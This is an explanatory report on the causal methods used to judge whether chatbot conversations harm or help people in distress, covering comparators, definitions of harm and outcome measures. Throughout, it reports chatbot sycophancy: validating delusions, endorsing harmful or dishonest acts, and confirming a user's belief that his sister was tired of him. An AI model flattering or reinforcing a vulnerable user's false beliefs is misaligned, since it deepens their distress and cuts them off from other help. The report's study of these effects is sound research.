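# Judging whether chatbot conversations harm or help people in distress, compared with what would have happened otherwise

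## People in distress who talk to chatbots, and the problem of comparison

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. People use them for searching, schoolwork and office tasks, and many also talk to them about loneliness, panic, suicidal thoughts or convictions that nobody around them shares. Over the following weeks, some of these people get worse, some stay the same and some recover. To judge what part the chatbot played, we have to compare what happened to a person with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person if the chatbot, or one of its features, had been absent or different. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is the main reason the subject is difficult.

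Ruth and Owen, two invented people in their thirties who have had depression before, each spend six weeks talking to a chatbot late at night. In the seventh week, each arrives at an emergency department in a suicidal crisis. Ruth's depression was already deepening when she first opened the app, and she would have reached the same crisis without it. Owen would have avoided his crisis without the chatbot. In earlier bad spells he rang his sister, but this time he kept typing to the chatbot, which agreed that she was tired of hearing from him. A psychiatrist who read their files would find the same diagnosis, the same weeks of late-night use and the same admission. Reading the transcripts might not show whose crisis would have happened anyway, because Ruth's chatbot also agreed with plenty of bleak things.

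### Who talks to chatbots about distress, and to which ones

Developers build therapeutic chatbots to treat symptoms, companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI to act as a friend or partner, and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to help with any task. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. But people looking for emotional support mostly seem to turn to a chatbot they already use. In the seven-country survey behind *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), 79.7% of those who used a chatbot for support used ChatGPT.

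Many people in distress who talk to chatbots never set out to find support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes this support as a by-product of ordinary tasks. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei, interviewed by Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, calls the process "relational drift". This makes research harder because the exposure has no clear start date, unlike a course of therapy, which has a first appointment. For example, someone might start using a chatbot for spreadsheets in March and be discussing a divorce with it by June.

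Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on the question asked. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots and one in ten used them for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) splits the same survey by age and reports 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those aged 65 and over. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed 2,028 people in Britain, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. AISI counted companionship and social interaction as well as support, which may explain much of the gap between the British and US figures. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental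 Health Support* cites a review in which estimates of the share of AI users who turn to it for mental health ranged from 3% to 70%. This range suggests that researchers are counting different things, as McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also suspect in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*.

In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The same team had found 13.1% in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, a survey from February and March 2025 with slightly different wording. Of the young people who had asked for such advice, 91.7% rated it somewhat or very helpful, though only 25.0% chose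 "very", and 63.3% had told nobody about it. Studies that rely on medical notes to separate users from non-users will therefore misclassify many users.

Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveyed 812 outpatients at a university hospital in Essen, Germany, all with at least one diagnosed mental disorder. They found that 245 (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of these users, 62.2% chose ChatGPT, and almost none used a therapeutic chatbot. Of the 197 users who answered a question about crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot during one, and 82 of those 121 found it unhelpful.

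Nine in ten young Americans found chatbot advice helpful, while two in three German patients who tried a chatbot in a crisis did not. The questions differ, since it is harder to help someone in a crisis than someone in a bad mood, but the difference in samples matters more. A hospital clinic sees people for whom the chatbot was not enough, and someone it helped through a crisis may never have booked an appointment. No survey can include people who died. Data on suicidal thoughts in particular are scarce. Heo, McBride and colleagues wrote in August 2026, in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, that nobody knew how many people intend to take such thoughts to a chatbot, and their own sample was 58 people.

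### How a conversation could harm, and how it could help

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it, and that others in their culture do not share. Psychosis is a wider loss of contact with reality, which can include delusions, hallucinations (hearing or seeing things that are not there) and disorganised thinking. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passing wish to be dead to a definite plan. A suicide attempt is a non-fatal act of self-harm with at least some intention to die. "AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. The reported cases mostly involve delusions.

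The main worry about delusions is that a chatbot may reinforce them through sycophancy, its tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, trace sycophancy partly to training, because developers tune models towards replies that users find helpful and satisfying, which favours agreement. For example, a man might tell a chatbot that the number plates in his street carry a message for him. A friend would look doubtful, or ask how he had been sleeping. The chatbot tells him that he has noticed something most people miss. The model generates its next reply from the conversation so far, so the message in the number plates has become a premise. The model may also make up supporting details, an error that engineers, confusingly, also call hallucination. The man comes back more certain, and the chatbot agrees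 with him again. If he has stopped seeing his friend, there is no one to question the belief.

This account is plausible, and some cases fit it. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man with no psychiatric diagnosis who opened ChatGPT for his son's assignment and, over three weeks, became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. But they call their mechanism provisional, and they think it equally plausible that people who are already vulnerable are drawn into intensive use, which then makes them worse. Little research exists to decide between these explanations. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles, but only seven dealt with AI psychosis, and the reviewers describe that literature as largely conceptual.

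The case for help is simpler. Suicidal crises can happen at any hour and often peak and pass within hours or days. A chatbot that answers at three in the morning can fill the time, get a person to put their thoughts into words, talk them through a breathing exercise, or persuade them to ring a crisis line. Users in *From Chatbots to Confidants* rated round-the-clock availability as the greatest benefit, at 4.26 out of 5. One patient in Essen had typed to a chatbot "when I was planning a suicide attempt, to have someone to talk to". Chatbots don't always replace other people, either. A participant in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) used one to "work out how to start a difficult conversation".

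Much the same properties of chatbots produce the benefits in this account and the harms in the other. Constant availability helps one person get through the night but keeps another awake until dawn elaborating a theory. Warm agreement may calm someone who is ashamed, but it may also confirm the beliefs of someone who is deluded. Finding out which effect is larger therefore requires a comparison, not just reasoning about mechanisms.

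### Potential outcomes

Let Y be 1 if a person reaches a crisis within three months and 0 if not. Statisticians say each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the chatbot and Y(0) without it. The chatbot's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). The table adds two more invented people, Ines and Karl, to Ruth and Owen.

| Person | Y(1), with the chatbot | Y(0), without it | Y(1) − Y(0) | Effect of the chatbot |
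|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 (crisis) | 1 (crisis) | 0 | None; the crisis was coming anyway |
| Owen | 1 (crisis) | 0 (no crisis) | +1 | Brought on a crisis |
| Ines | 0 (no crisis) | 1 (crisis) | −1 | Prevented a crisis |
| Karl | 0 (no crisis) | 0 (no crisis) | 0 | None; he was never heading for one |

Only the inventor of the example can fill in the whole table. All four people used the chatbot, so in real life the Y(0) column would be blank, Ruth would look exactly like Owen, and Ines would look exactly like Karl. (What "without it" should mean, whether nothing at all, a web search or a call to a sister, is a choice in its own right.)

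The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over the group, here (0 + 1 − 1 + 0) / 4 = 0. A product with an average effect of zero can still harm people. This one put Owen in hospital, and the average is zero only because it also kept Ines out.

Randomisation lets researchers estimate an average effect without seeing both outcomes for anyone. A researcher flips a coin for each of several thousand volunteers and gives the chatbot to those who get heads. The coin has no connection with anyone's Y(1) or Y(0), so apart from luck both groups contain the same mix of people like Ruth, Owen, Ines and Karl. The crisis rate in the chatbot group estimates the average of Y(1), the rate in the other group estimates the average of Y(0), and the difference estimates the average effect. Luck matters a lot in small groups. Among the four people above, the estimate is +0.5 if only Ruth and Owen get the chatbot,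 and −0.5 if only Ines and Karl do. The estimates from all six possible ways of splitting them into pairs average exactly 0, the true answer, and with thousands of people a single split will usually give an estimate close to the true one. But no trial of this kind can show which people are like Owen, and a court hearing a lawsuit over one death needs to know that.

Outside a randomized trial, people decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, and their reasons may also affect how they fare. Statisticians call this confounding. The most important form here is confounding by distress, in which people who are already getting worse are more likely to turn to a chatbot. There is good evidence that distress and AI use go together. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health* describes a survey of 675 US students in which severe depression, severe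 anxiety and suicidality were each associated with roughly twice the likelihood of using AI for mental health. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study of adults who use generative AI, in which nearly a third of all users and almost half of those in severe distress turned to it for help with their mental health.

A twofold difference is enough to produce an alarming result from nothing. Imagine 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 are in severe distress. Of the severely distressed, 20% will reach a crisis; of the others, 2% will. The chatbot has no effect on anyone. Suppose 40% of the severely distressed use it and 20% of the others. That makes 2,400 users, 192 of whom reach a crisis (8.0%), and 7,600 non-users, 368 of whom do (4.8%). Users end in crisis about two-thirds more often than non-users, and the chatbot did nothing. In general,

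difference between users and non-users = average effect among users + (average Y(0) of users − average Y(0) of non-users).

In the example, the first term on the right is zero, so the bracketed term accounts for all 3.2 percentage points. Randomisation works because it moves the bracketed term towards zero.

The bracketed term can also be negative. *From Chatbots to Confidants* found that people who used chatbots for support tended to be better educated and better off than those who did not, and these advantages tend to protect mental health. That would make chatbots look more beneficial than they are. Age also complicates the comparison, since first episodes of psychosis usually come in the late teens and twenties, when chatbot use is highest.

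### Why suicide and psychosis are hard cases

Deaths by suicide are rare. Worldwide, roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, so researchers following 10,000 typical people for a year would expect about one death. Suicidal thoughts are far more common. In a US survey cited by McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 20.4% of high-school students had considered suicide. Such thoughts are therefore easier to study, but they are a poor stand-in for death because the great majority of people who have them do not die by suicide. Mills Rodrigo notes that OpenAI reports over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. At the world's average rate, about 80,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if no conversation ever changed anything. Any collection of tragic cases has to be compared with what would be expected among that many people anyway, as do OpenAI's own percentages of users who show signs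 of crisis in a given week.

A case can also have several possible causes. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychotic illness who came to believe, after long sessions with a chatbot, that she could communicate with her dead brother. The chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged her and told her she was not crazy. She was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis. The sleep loss may have been a separate cause, or it may have been how the chatbot harmed her, if the conversations kept her up.

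Both conditions also come and go, and people tend to look for help when they are at their worst. Someone at their worst will probably be better in a month whatever they do, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. If distress in a population averages 10 points on a questionnaire, and scores a month apart correlate at 0.6, people who score 20 today will score, on average, 10 + 0.6 × (20 − 10) = 16 next month. They improve by 4 points with no treatment, while the population average stays the same. If they opened a chatbot on the day they scored 20, they may well credit it with the improvement. Some of the 91.7% who found chatbot advice helpful could be doing this. McBain, Cantor and colleagues raise a different doubt, that the ratings may reflect flattery more than good advice.

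Timing can also make a chatbot look harmful when it isn't. A person who starts talking to one two weeks before their lowest point will get worse over those two weeks, and the chatbot will look like the cause. If the same person had started at their lowest point, the chatbot would have seemed to help, because they would have improved from then on.

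## Choosing the comparison and defining harm

We can't say whether a chatbot harmed someone until we name a comparator, meaning the alternative against which we compare chatbot use. Owen's crisis counts as harm from the chatbot only because he would otherwise have rung his sister. Suppose she had been abroad that autumn and, without the chatbot, he would have spent those six weeks lying awake alone and ended up in the same emergency department, or never reached it. Then the same conversations did him no harm and perhaps some good.

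The choice of comparison can determine whether a chatbot appears to help or harm, as well as the size of the effect. Imagine that 10% of people who talk to a chatbot during a bad month reach a crisis, that 13% would if they sat alone, that 7% would if they talked to a friend, and that users are otherwise alike. If 70% of them would have sat alone and 30% would have talked to a friend, the crisis rate without the chatbot would be 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 7 = 11.2%, so the chatbot prevents 12 crises per 1,000 users. If only 40% would have sat alone and 60% would have talked to a friend, the rate without it would be 9.4%, so the same chatbot adds 6 crises per 1,000. With an even split, the chatbot has no net effect on the number of crises.

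### Four questions

People who ask whether chatbots harm users in distress are usually asking one of four things, and they often don't say which.

| Question | Comparison | Who mostly needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A population that can use chatbots, against the same population if it could not | A regulator weighing a ban or an age limit |
| Alternative | One person's chatbot use, against what that person would probably have done instead | A clinician advising a patient |
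| Version | One model or setting, against another | A developer deciding what to release |
| Reply | One message at one point in a conversation, against a different message at that point | A court hearing a claim over a single death |

The question of access to chatbots covers everyone, including people who don't use them but whose friends do. Without chatbots, users would turn to search engines, forums, relatives and helplines, and a regulator has to guess in what proportions. A clinician has an easier task because she can ask a particular patient who else they can turn to, such as a sister who answers the phone.

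Developers can't control whether a user has a friend or relative to talk to, but they can choose between this month's model and last month's. If the new model leads to fewer crises, they should release it, even if talking to a friend would help more than either model. In court, a family's lawyer may point to one exchange and argue that a different reply would have kept someone alive. A claim that the whole product was badly designed also requires comparing versions. Whether a chatbot does better than a friend, whether one version does better than another, and whether a different reply would have prevented a death are separate questions, and answering one rarely answers the others.

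### What the *Science* study of sycophancy compared

A prominent study shows how easy it is to confuse these questions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) concluded that sycophancy is "both prevalent and harmful". To measure how common it is, they gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, humans endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often. On 6,560 descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the user 47% of the time. The remaining 2,000 prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct in a quarrel. The forum had ruled against all of these posters, but the models sided with them 51% of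 the time.

Their main finding is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be an average difference in percentage points rather than a ratio, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero. The researchers had chosen only posts that the forum had condemned.

They then ran three randomized experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel where people online thought they were in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives in an eight-turn live chat with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who had the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being "in the right", and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also thought the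 replies were better and were 13% more inclined to use the model again.

This is good evidence on the version question. The researchers registered their analyses in advance, the result held in all three experiments, and the sycophantic model in the live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. A developer deciding how agreeable to make a chatbot should take the result seriously.

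This research does not show that people would have been better off without the chatbot. The researcher Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), points out that someone who has fallen out with a colleague would normally talk to a spouse or a friend. Few spouses respond like the non-sycophantic model in one experiment, which researchers had instructed to answer as someone who found the user's actions "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The human replies in the prevalence study came from strangers and advice columnists, who are also a poor guide to how friends respond. Tappin thinks friends may be even more sycophantic than chatbots, though he does not claim to know.

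The experiments also had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. In the live chats, the average rating was roughly 5.2 after the sycophantic model and 4.2 after the disapproving one. Without knowing the average for people who talked to nobody, we can't tell whether the sycophantic model raised ratings, the disapproving one lowered them, or both. The researchers suggest that uncritical affirmation may leave users worse off than if they had never sought advice. They may be right, but the experiments couldn't test this because every participant received advice.

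Their second experiment does bear on friends. They told half the participants that the reply came from a person, although an AI had written all the replies. Approval shifted people's judgments by about the same amount under either label. A friend who flatters as much as a chatbot would therefore probably do about as much damage, so the comparison depends on how often friends flatter. Feeling more in the right is a harm if you were in the wrong, but some of the people who described their own quarrels may have had a point.

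Tappin thinks the right comparator depends on what a study aims to learn. A trial against a waiting list, like that of the therapeutic chatbot Therabot, is informative about people who would otherwise be waiting. Experiments on loneliness have given different results for the same chatbot depending on whether the control group talked to a stranger or watched videos. To learn what chatbots do to individuals and society, he argues, researchers should compare chatbot use with whatever people would otherwise have been doing.

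Lawmakers have left the same gap. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that lead someone to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines on what "otherwise" means. It could mean no AI, a different version of the same AI, or the other people and sources the person might have turned to. Someone will eventually have to decide, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover.

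### What people say they would have done instead

Two surveys asked people in serious distress about their alternatives. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis, recruited through the charity Mental Health America, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. Most of the 53 had other people in their lives. Only 7.5% had never tried turning to friends in a crisis, and 15.1% had never tried family. But when they described one memorable occasion, 32% said they had no access to a professional or a peer at the time, 33% said they feared being judged, and 26% said they didn't want to be a burden.

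In 40% of cases the trigger was trouble with, or the loss of, someone close, which can remove the person the respondent would otherwise have called. One respondent, whose only support was a boyfriend, wrote, "It was him I was having problems with, so I turned to AI". More than half of the respondents had never tried a helpline, and none reported contacting one after the conversation, even when the chatbot had urged it. A helpline is therefore a poor comparator for this group, even if it matches official advice.

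After the conversation, 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer and 20% sought professional care, so using the chatbot did not rule out human support. The chatbot may have made those contacts possible or delayed them by a night. The experts were also divided. One clinician remarked that crises happen outside therapists' office hours, while the leader of a support group for obsessive-compulsive disorder thought human contact was more worthwhile because it was harder.

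*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for support, 51.5% of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Among those not receiving professional care, 81% agreed that AI "substitutes for some support I would otherwise seek", compared with 56% of those in care. For 16.3% of the sample, AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts. These figures suggest that AI may be replacing other support, but 40.1% of the sample said they had no one they trusted to talk to, and 62.4% had turned to AI because they did not want to burden or worry another person. The researchers say their data cannot show whether AI displaced other support or filled its absence.

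People who would have sought other support would not always have got it. A man who would otherwise have joined a five-month queue for a therapist can truthfully agree with the survey's statement, even though he would have spent those five months without that support. The question also covers a whole year, while what matters may be what someone would have done on one night. And people have to reconstruct what they would have done in a state of mind they are no longer in. Owen might honestly report that he would never have rung his sister because she was tired of hearing from him, but the chatbot had helped to confirm that belief.

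Both samples include only people who chose a chatbot, so they leave out anyone who went to a neighbour instead. Four in five of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents were satisfied with the conversation they described, and satisfied people may remember their other options as worse than they were.

Tappin suggests borrowing better methods from research on what social media replaces. Researchers in that field have asked people to give up a service for a while and observed what they did instead, or prompted them on their phones during the day to record what they were doing. Records of online activity are less useful because they miss offline activities, such as visiting a neighbour. Asking suicidal people to give up something they rely on raises ethical problems, so the best method may be hardest to use with the people for whom the answer matters most.

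Even a perfect answer would go out of date, because wide adoption of chatbots changes the alternatives. In Tappin's example, the friend you would have called may be busy talking to their own chatbot. A person's own chatbot use can also change their alternatives. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* cites experiments by Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley in which people underestimated how willing others were to help, and suggests that someone who keeps taking their troubles to a chatbot has fewer chances to discover this. The alternatives could also improve, if chatbots take the easier calls and helplines start answering faster.

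This causes a problem for trials because the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) make sense as two fixed numbers per person only if one person's outcome does not depend on whether other people use the chatbot, an assumption statisticians call non-interference. A trial that withholds chatbots from 500 people in a country where everyone else has them can estimate what those 500 gain or lose, but not what the country would be like without chatbots. Its result may therefore answer the alternative question well and still be a poor answer to the access question.

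### Three definitions of harm

Philosophers have argued for decades about what it means to harm someone. The most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an event harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. In potential-outcomes notation, where Y = 1 means a crisis, the chatbot harmed everyone for whom Y(1) − Y(0) = +1, which in the earlier table is only Owen.

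Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a quantity. They replace "had it not happened" with a default action, which the person applying the definition must name. For a drug it might be a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it might be standard clinical practice. The harm of what was actually done is then

harm = sum over possible outcomes y\* of P(y\* under the default action, given what actually happened) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y)),

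where y is the actual outcome and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. Give a crisis the value 0 and no crisis the value 1. If there was a 70% chance that Owen would have avoided his crisis by ringing his sister, the harm to him is 0.7. (For yes-or-no outcomes like this one, the harm to someone who had the crisis equals the probability of necessity, the chance that it would not have occurred otherwise.) The "max" matters because it stops the ways in which he might have fared worse from cancelling the ways in which he might have fared better.

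Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of wellbeing that serves as the standard for the situation. An action harms someone if the outcome falls below that level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. They also use a more permissive idea of causation, in which an action can cause an outcome that would have happened without it. It is enough that the outcome would have changed without the action if some other facts had stayed as they actually were.

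The three accounts agree about Owen, but they come apart on harder cases.

Suppose a woman tells a general-purpose chatbot at midnight that she cannot face tomorrow. It answers with three bland paragraphs, and her night goes just as it would have if she had never opened the app. Compared with no conversation, the chatbot did her no harm on any of the accounts. But on the counterfactual comparative account, its reply is a harm when compared with the best one it could have given. That seems too strong, since nearly every reply is worse than some other possible reply.

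Beckers and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with an example in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it sounds odd to say that Batman harmed him. Robin had no reason to expect clubs, so his outcome is not below the default. If he were Batman's caddy and received a new set every season, the default would be higher and keeping the clubs would be a harm. By the same reasoning, a bland reply from a spreadsheet tool may merely fail to help, while the same reply from an app sold as crisis support may be a harm. Richens and colleagues can also reach either verdict, depending on whether they take silence or a competent reply as the default action.

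**A death that another cause would have brought about.** Suppose a chatbot deepens a man's despair one evening and he dies. A letter already in the post, saying he has lost his home, would have led to his death the next day. If the outcome is death within three months, it is the same with or without the chatbot, so the chatbot did not harm him under the counterfactual comparative account. The formula above also gives zero, but Richens and colleagues offer a more complex version for such cases. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the letter did not kill him, since he died before it arrived. If the conversation is then removed, he lives, so on their account the conversation caused his death and harmed him.

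This man and Ruth have the same potential outcomes, Y(1) = Y(0) = 1, but the chatbot brought on his death and did nothing to bring on Ruth's crisis. Their situations would look the same in a trial that records only who died within three months. A regulator counting deaths over that period may not need to distinguish them, because a ban would have saved neither person. A court might care a great deal about the difference. Choosing a shorter period would separate the two cases, since without the chatbot the man would have been alive the next morning.

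**A chatbot that does less good than a friend.** A man feels a little better after an hour with a chatbot but would have felt much better after an hour with an old friend. On the counterfactual comparative account, the chatbot harmed him if the comparison is with the friend and benefited him if it is with an empty evening. For Richens and colleagues, the verdict depends in the same way on the default action. On an account that uses a default utility, the friend's company matters only if the man could count on it. The case for harm is good if the two of them talked every Thursday and the chatbot persuaded him to skip the call, but very weak if they had not spoken since 2019.

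Measuring harm against a default action can also miss some harms. The formula of Richens and colleagues always gives zero harm when an agent takes the default action. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who correctly prescribes a drug still harms a patient who turns out to have a rare and severe allergy to it. One respondent to Ajmani and colleagues grew increasingly frustrated because a chatbot kept telling them to call a helpline. If giving the helpline number is the default action, the formula can never count that reply as harmful, whatever its effect on the person.

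The default utility has the opposite weakness, because it can be set almost anywhere. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing it and regard the flexibility as a feature, because it shows where people disagree. This flexibility is useful in a courtroom, where both sides can argue over what a user was entitled to expect, but less useful in a controlled trial, which needs a number fixed in advance. Most of the chatbot studies in this report measure harm in the plain counterfactual sense, against whatever the control group received.

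### How a zero average effect can hide harm

Richens and colleagues give an example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either one, 200 of every 1,000 patients die. The 200 who die under the first treatment would have died anyway, but about 100 of those who die under the second would have lived without treatment. A trial that compares death rates would find no difference between the treatments, but doctors and patients would strongly prefer the first.

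Benefits and harms cancel out in the average, as they did for Ines and Owen. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected gain in wellbeing equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An average effect of zero therefore doesn't show that a change is harmless, as Kallus (2022) argues in *What's the Harm?*. He proposes also reporting the fraction negatively affected, which for chatbots is the share of people who have the bad outcome with the chatbot but would have avoided it without the chatbot.

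Nobody can measure this fraction directly, because it depends on both potential outcomes of the same person. But the risks in the two groups of a trial put limits on it. Let p1 be the risk of a crisis with the chatbot and p0 the risk without it. Everyone whom the chatbot harmed had a crisis with it, so the fraction cannot exceed p1. All of them would have been fine without it, so the fraction cannot exceed 1 − p0 either. And since p1 − p0 equals the fraction harmed minus the fraction rescued, the fraction harmed must be at least p1 − p0. Putting these together,

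max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ fraction negatively affected ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

If a trial finds a 10% risk of crisis both with and without the chatbot, the average effect is zero. Among 1,000 people, the same 100 might reach a crisis either way, in which case the chatbot changes nobody's outcome. Or it might cause a crisis in 100 people who would otherwise have been fine and prevent one in 100 others. Anything in between is also possible, so the chatbot harms between 0 and 100 people and prevents a crisis in the same number. If people's outcomes with the chatbot were unrelated to their outcomes without it, that number would be 90. People who are vulnerable in one situation tend to be vulnerable in the other, so the true number is probably lower, but the trial cannot show how much lower.

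A larger trial would not help, because the uncertainty does not depend on sample size. A good average result does not rule out harm either. If the chatbot cut the risk from 10% to 8%, it could still have harmed up to 80 people in 1,000 if it also protected 100 others.

Kallus narrows the range with baseline data, which is what researchers know about each person before the trial starts. He works out the limits separately for each kind of person and then averages them. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people score as very high risk on a questionnaire. Of these, 70 would have a crisis without the chatbot and 60 would have one with it. Of the other 900, 30 would have a crisis without it and 40 would have one with it, so the totals are still 100 and 100.

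In the high-risk group, the chatbot may have harmed anywhere from 0 to 30 people, since only 30 would have been fine without it. In the low-risk group, it must have harmed between 10 and 40. The overall range therefore narrows from 0–100 to 10–70, which means the chatbot harmed at least some people. The place to look for that harm is the low-risk group, whose members nobody was worried about.

This works less well for rare outcomes. Baseline data can lower the upper limit only if they identify people for whom p1 and p0 add up to more than 1, so the bad outcome must be more likely than not in at least one of the two conditions. That is feasible for "still depressed in three months", but nobody can predict suicide nearly that well. For suicide, better data can show that a chatbot must have harmed some people, but they will not bring the upper limit below p1.

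### Worsening, containing and relieving

Whether a crisis happens is a crude outcome, because distress rises and falls. A chatbot can affect its course in three ways. It worsens the course if the person ends up worse than they would have without it. It contains a deterioration if it holds back a decline that would otherwise have happened. It relieves the person if they recover and would not have otherwise. The table shows six invented people who all start with a score of 12 on a symptom questionnaire, where higher scores are worse.

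| Person | Later score with the chatbot | Later score without it | Change on record | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 18 | 12 | Got worse | Worsened |
| Ben | 15 | 18 | Got worse | Partly contained |
| Cleo | 12 | 18 | No change | Contained |
| Dev | 12 | 12 | No change | None |
| Elsa | 6 | 12 | Got better | Relieved |
| Finn | 9 | 6 | Got better | Worsened, by slowing a recovery |

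A before-and-after record holds only the starting score and the score with the chatbot, so Cleo and Dev look identical in it, although the chatbot spared Cleo a serious decline and did nothing for Dev. Ben looks like a milder version of Ada, although the chatbot helped him. Relief and worsening usually change the score, though the change may have other causes. Successful containment leaves the score unchanged, so it can be detected only by seeing that comparable people without the chatbot declined.

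A trial can therefore detect containment only if its control group gets worse. Many trials recruit people with mild or moderate symptoms and, as *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* notes, tend to exclude those at high risk. If hardly anyone in the control group was heading for a crisis, the trial will not find this benefit, even if it exists for other people.

The imbalance between visible harms and visible benefits is worse outside trials. Someone whom a chatbot pushed into psychosis may turn up in a hospital, a case report or a lawsuit, but a suicide attempt that a chatbot prevented leaves no trace except what the person says afterwards. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 107 people rated staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges as a very or extremely important goal, and 65 of them said AI helped them do so often or almost every time. They may be right, but they cannot observe what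 would have happened without AI any better than a researcher can, and many suicidal urges pass within hours whatever a person does.

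## Measuring whether a person gets better or worse

Whatever comparison researchers use, they have to find out how each person fared, but they can observe the most important outcomes least often.

| Outcome | How often researchers can take it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide deaths and attempts | Only when one occurs | All distress short of an attempt, and attempts that nobody reports |
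| Emergency visits and admissions | Continuously, from hospital records | People who stay away from hospital |
| Clinician interviews | Every few weeks or months | Whatever the patient keeps back |
| Questionnaires | Every two weeks, or daily for a single rating | Changes that the person doesn't notice or admit |
| Language in transcripts | With every message | State of mind, and life away from the screen |

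Most studies of chatbot users are too small to include any suicides, although about 49,000 people in the United States died by suicide in 2023, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. Attempts are far more common, and 9.5% of high-school students reported one in a US government survey cited by McBain and colleagues. But many people who attempt suicide never go to a hospital, so researchers have to rely on them to report it.

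Hospital records are dated, so they are easy to match with chatbot use, but they capture only a small part of the distress. Only 10.4% of the respondents in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* had stayed in a psychiatric ward in the past year, although about half had had suicidal thoughts. One in five had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional, including one who was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to take over. Hospital visits can also be mistaken for signs of harm. A chatbot that persuades a suicidal woman to go to an emergency department may save her life, but it also adds a visit to her records.

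A clinician can ask follow-up questions and tell a delusion from a figure of speech, but only if the patient talks. *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use* cites a meta-analysis in which only 44% of mental health patients with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told anyone about them.

### What the questionnaires measure

The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) asks how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered someone over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. According to *Depression mediates the association of healthy sleep patterns with suicidal ideation*, a cut-off of 10 identifies 88% of people with major depression and correctly rules it out in 85% of those without it. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of them with major depression, it would flag 88 of the 100 and also 135 people who don't have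 it. Because the questions cover two weeks, someone who fills in the form a week after starting to use a chatbot is partly describing the week before they started.

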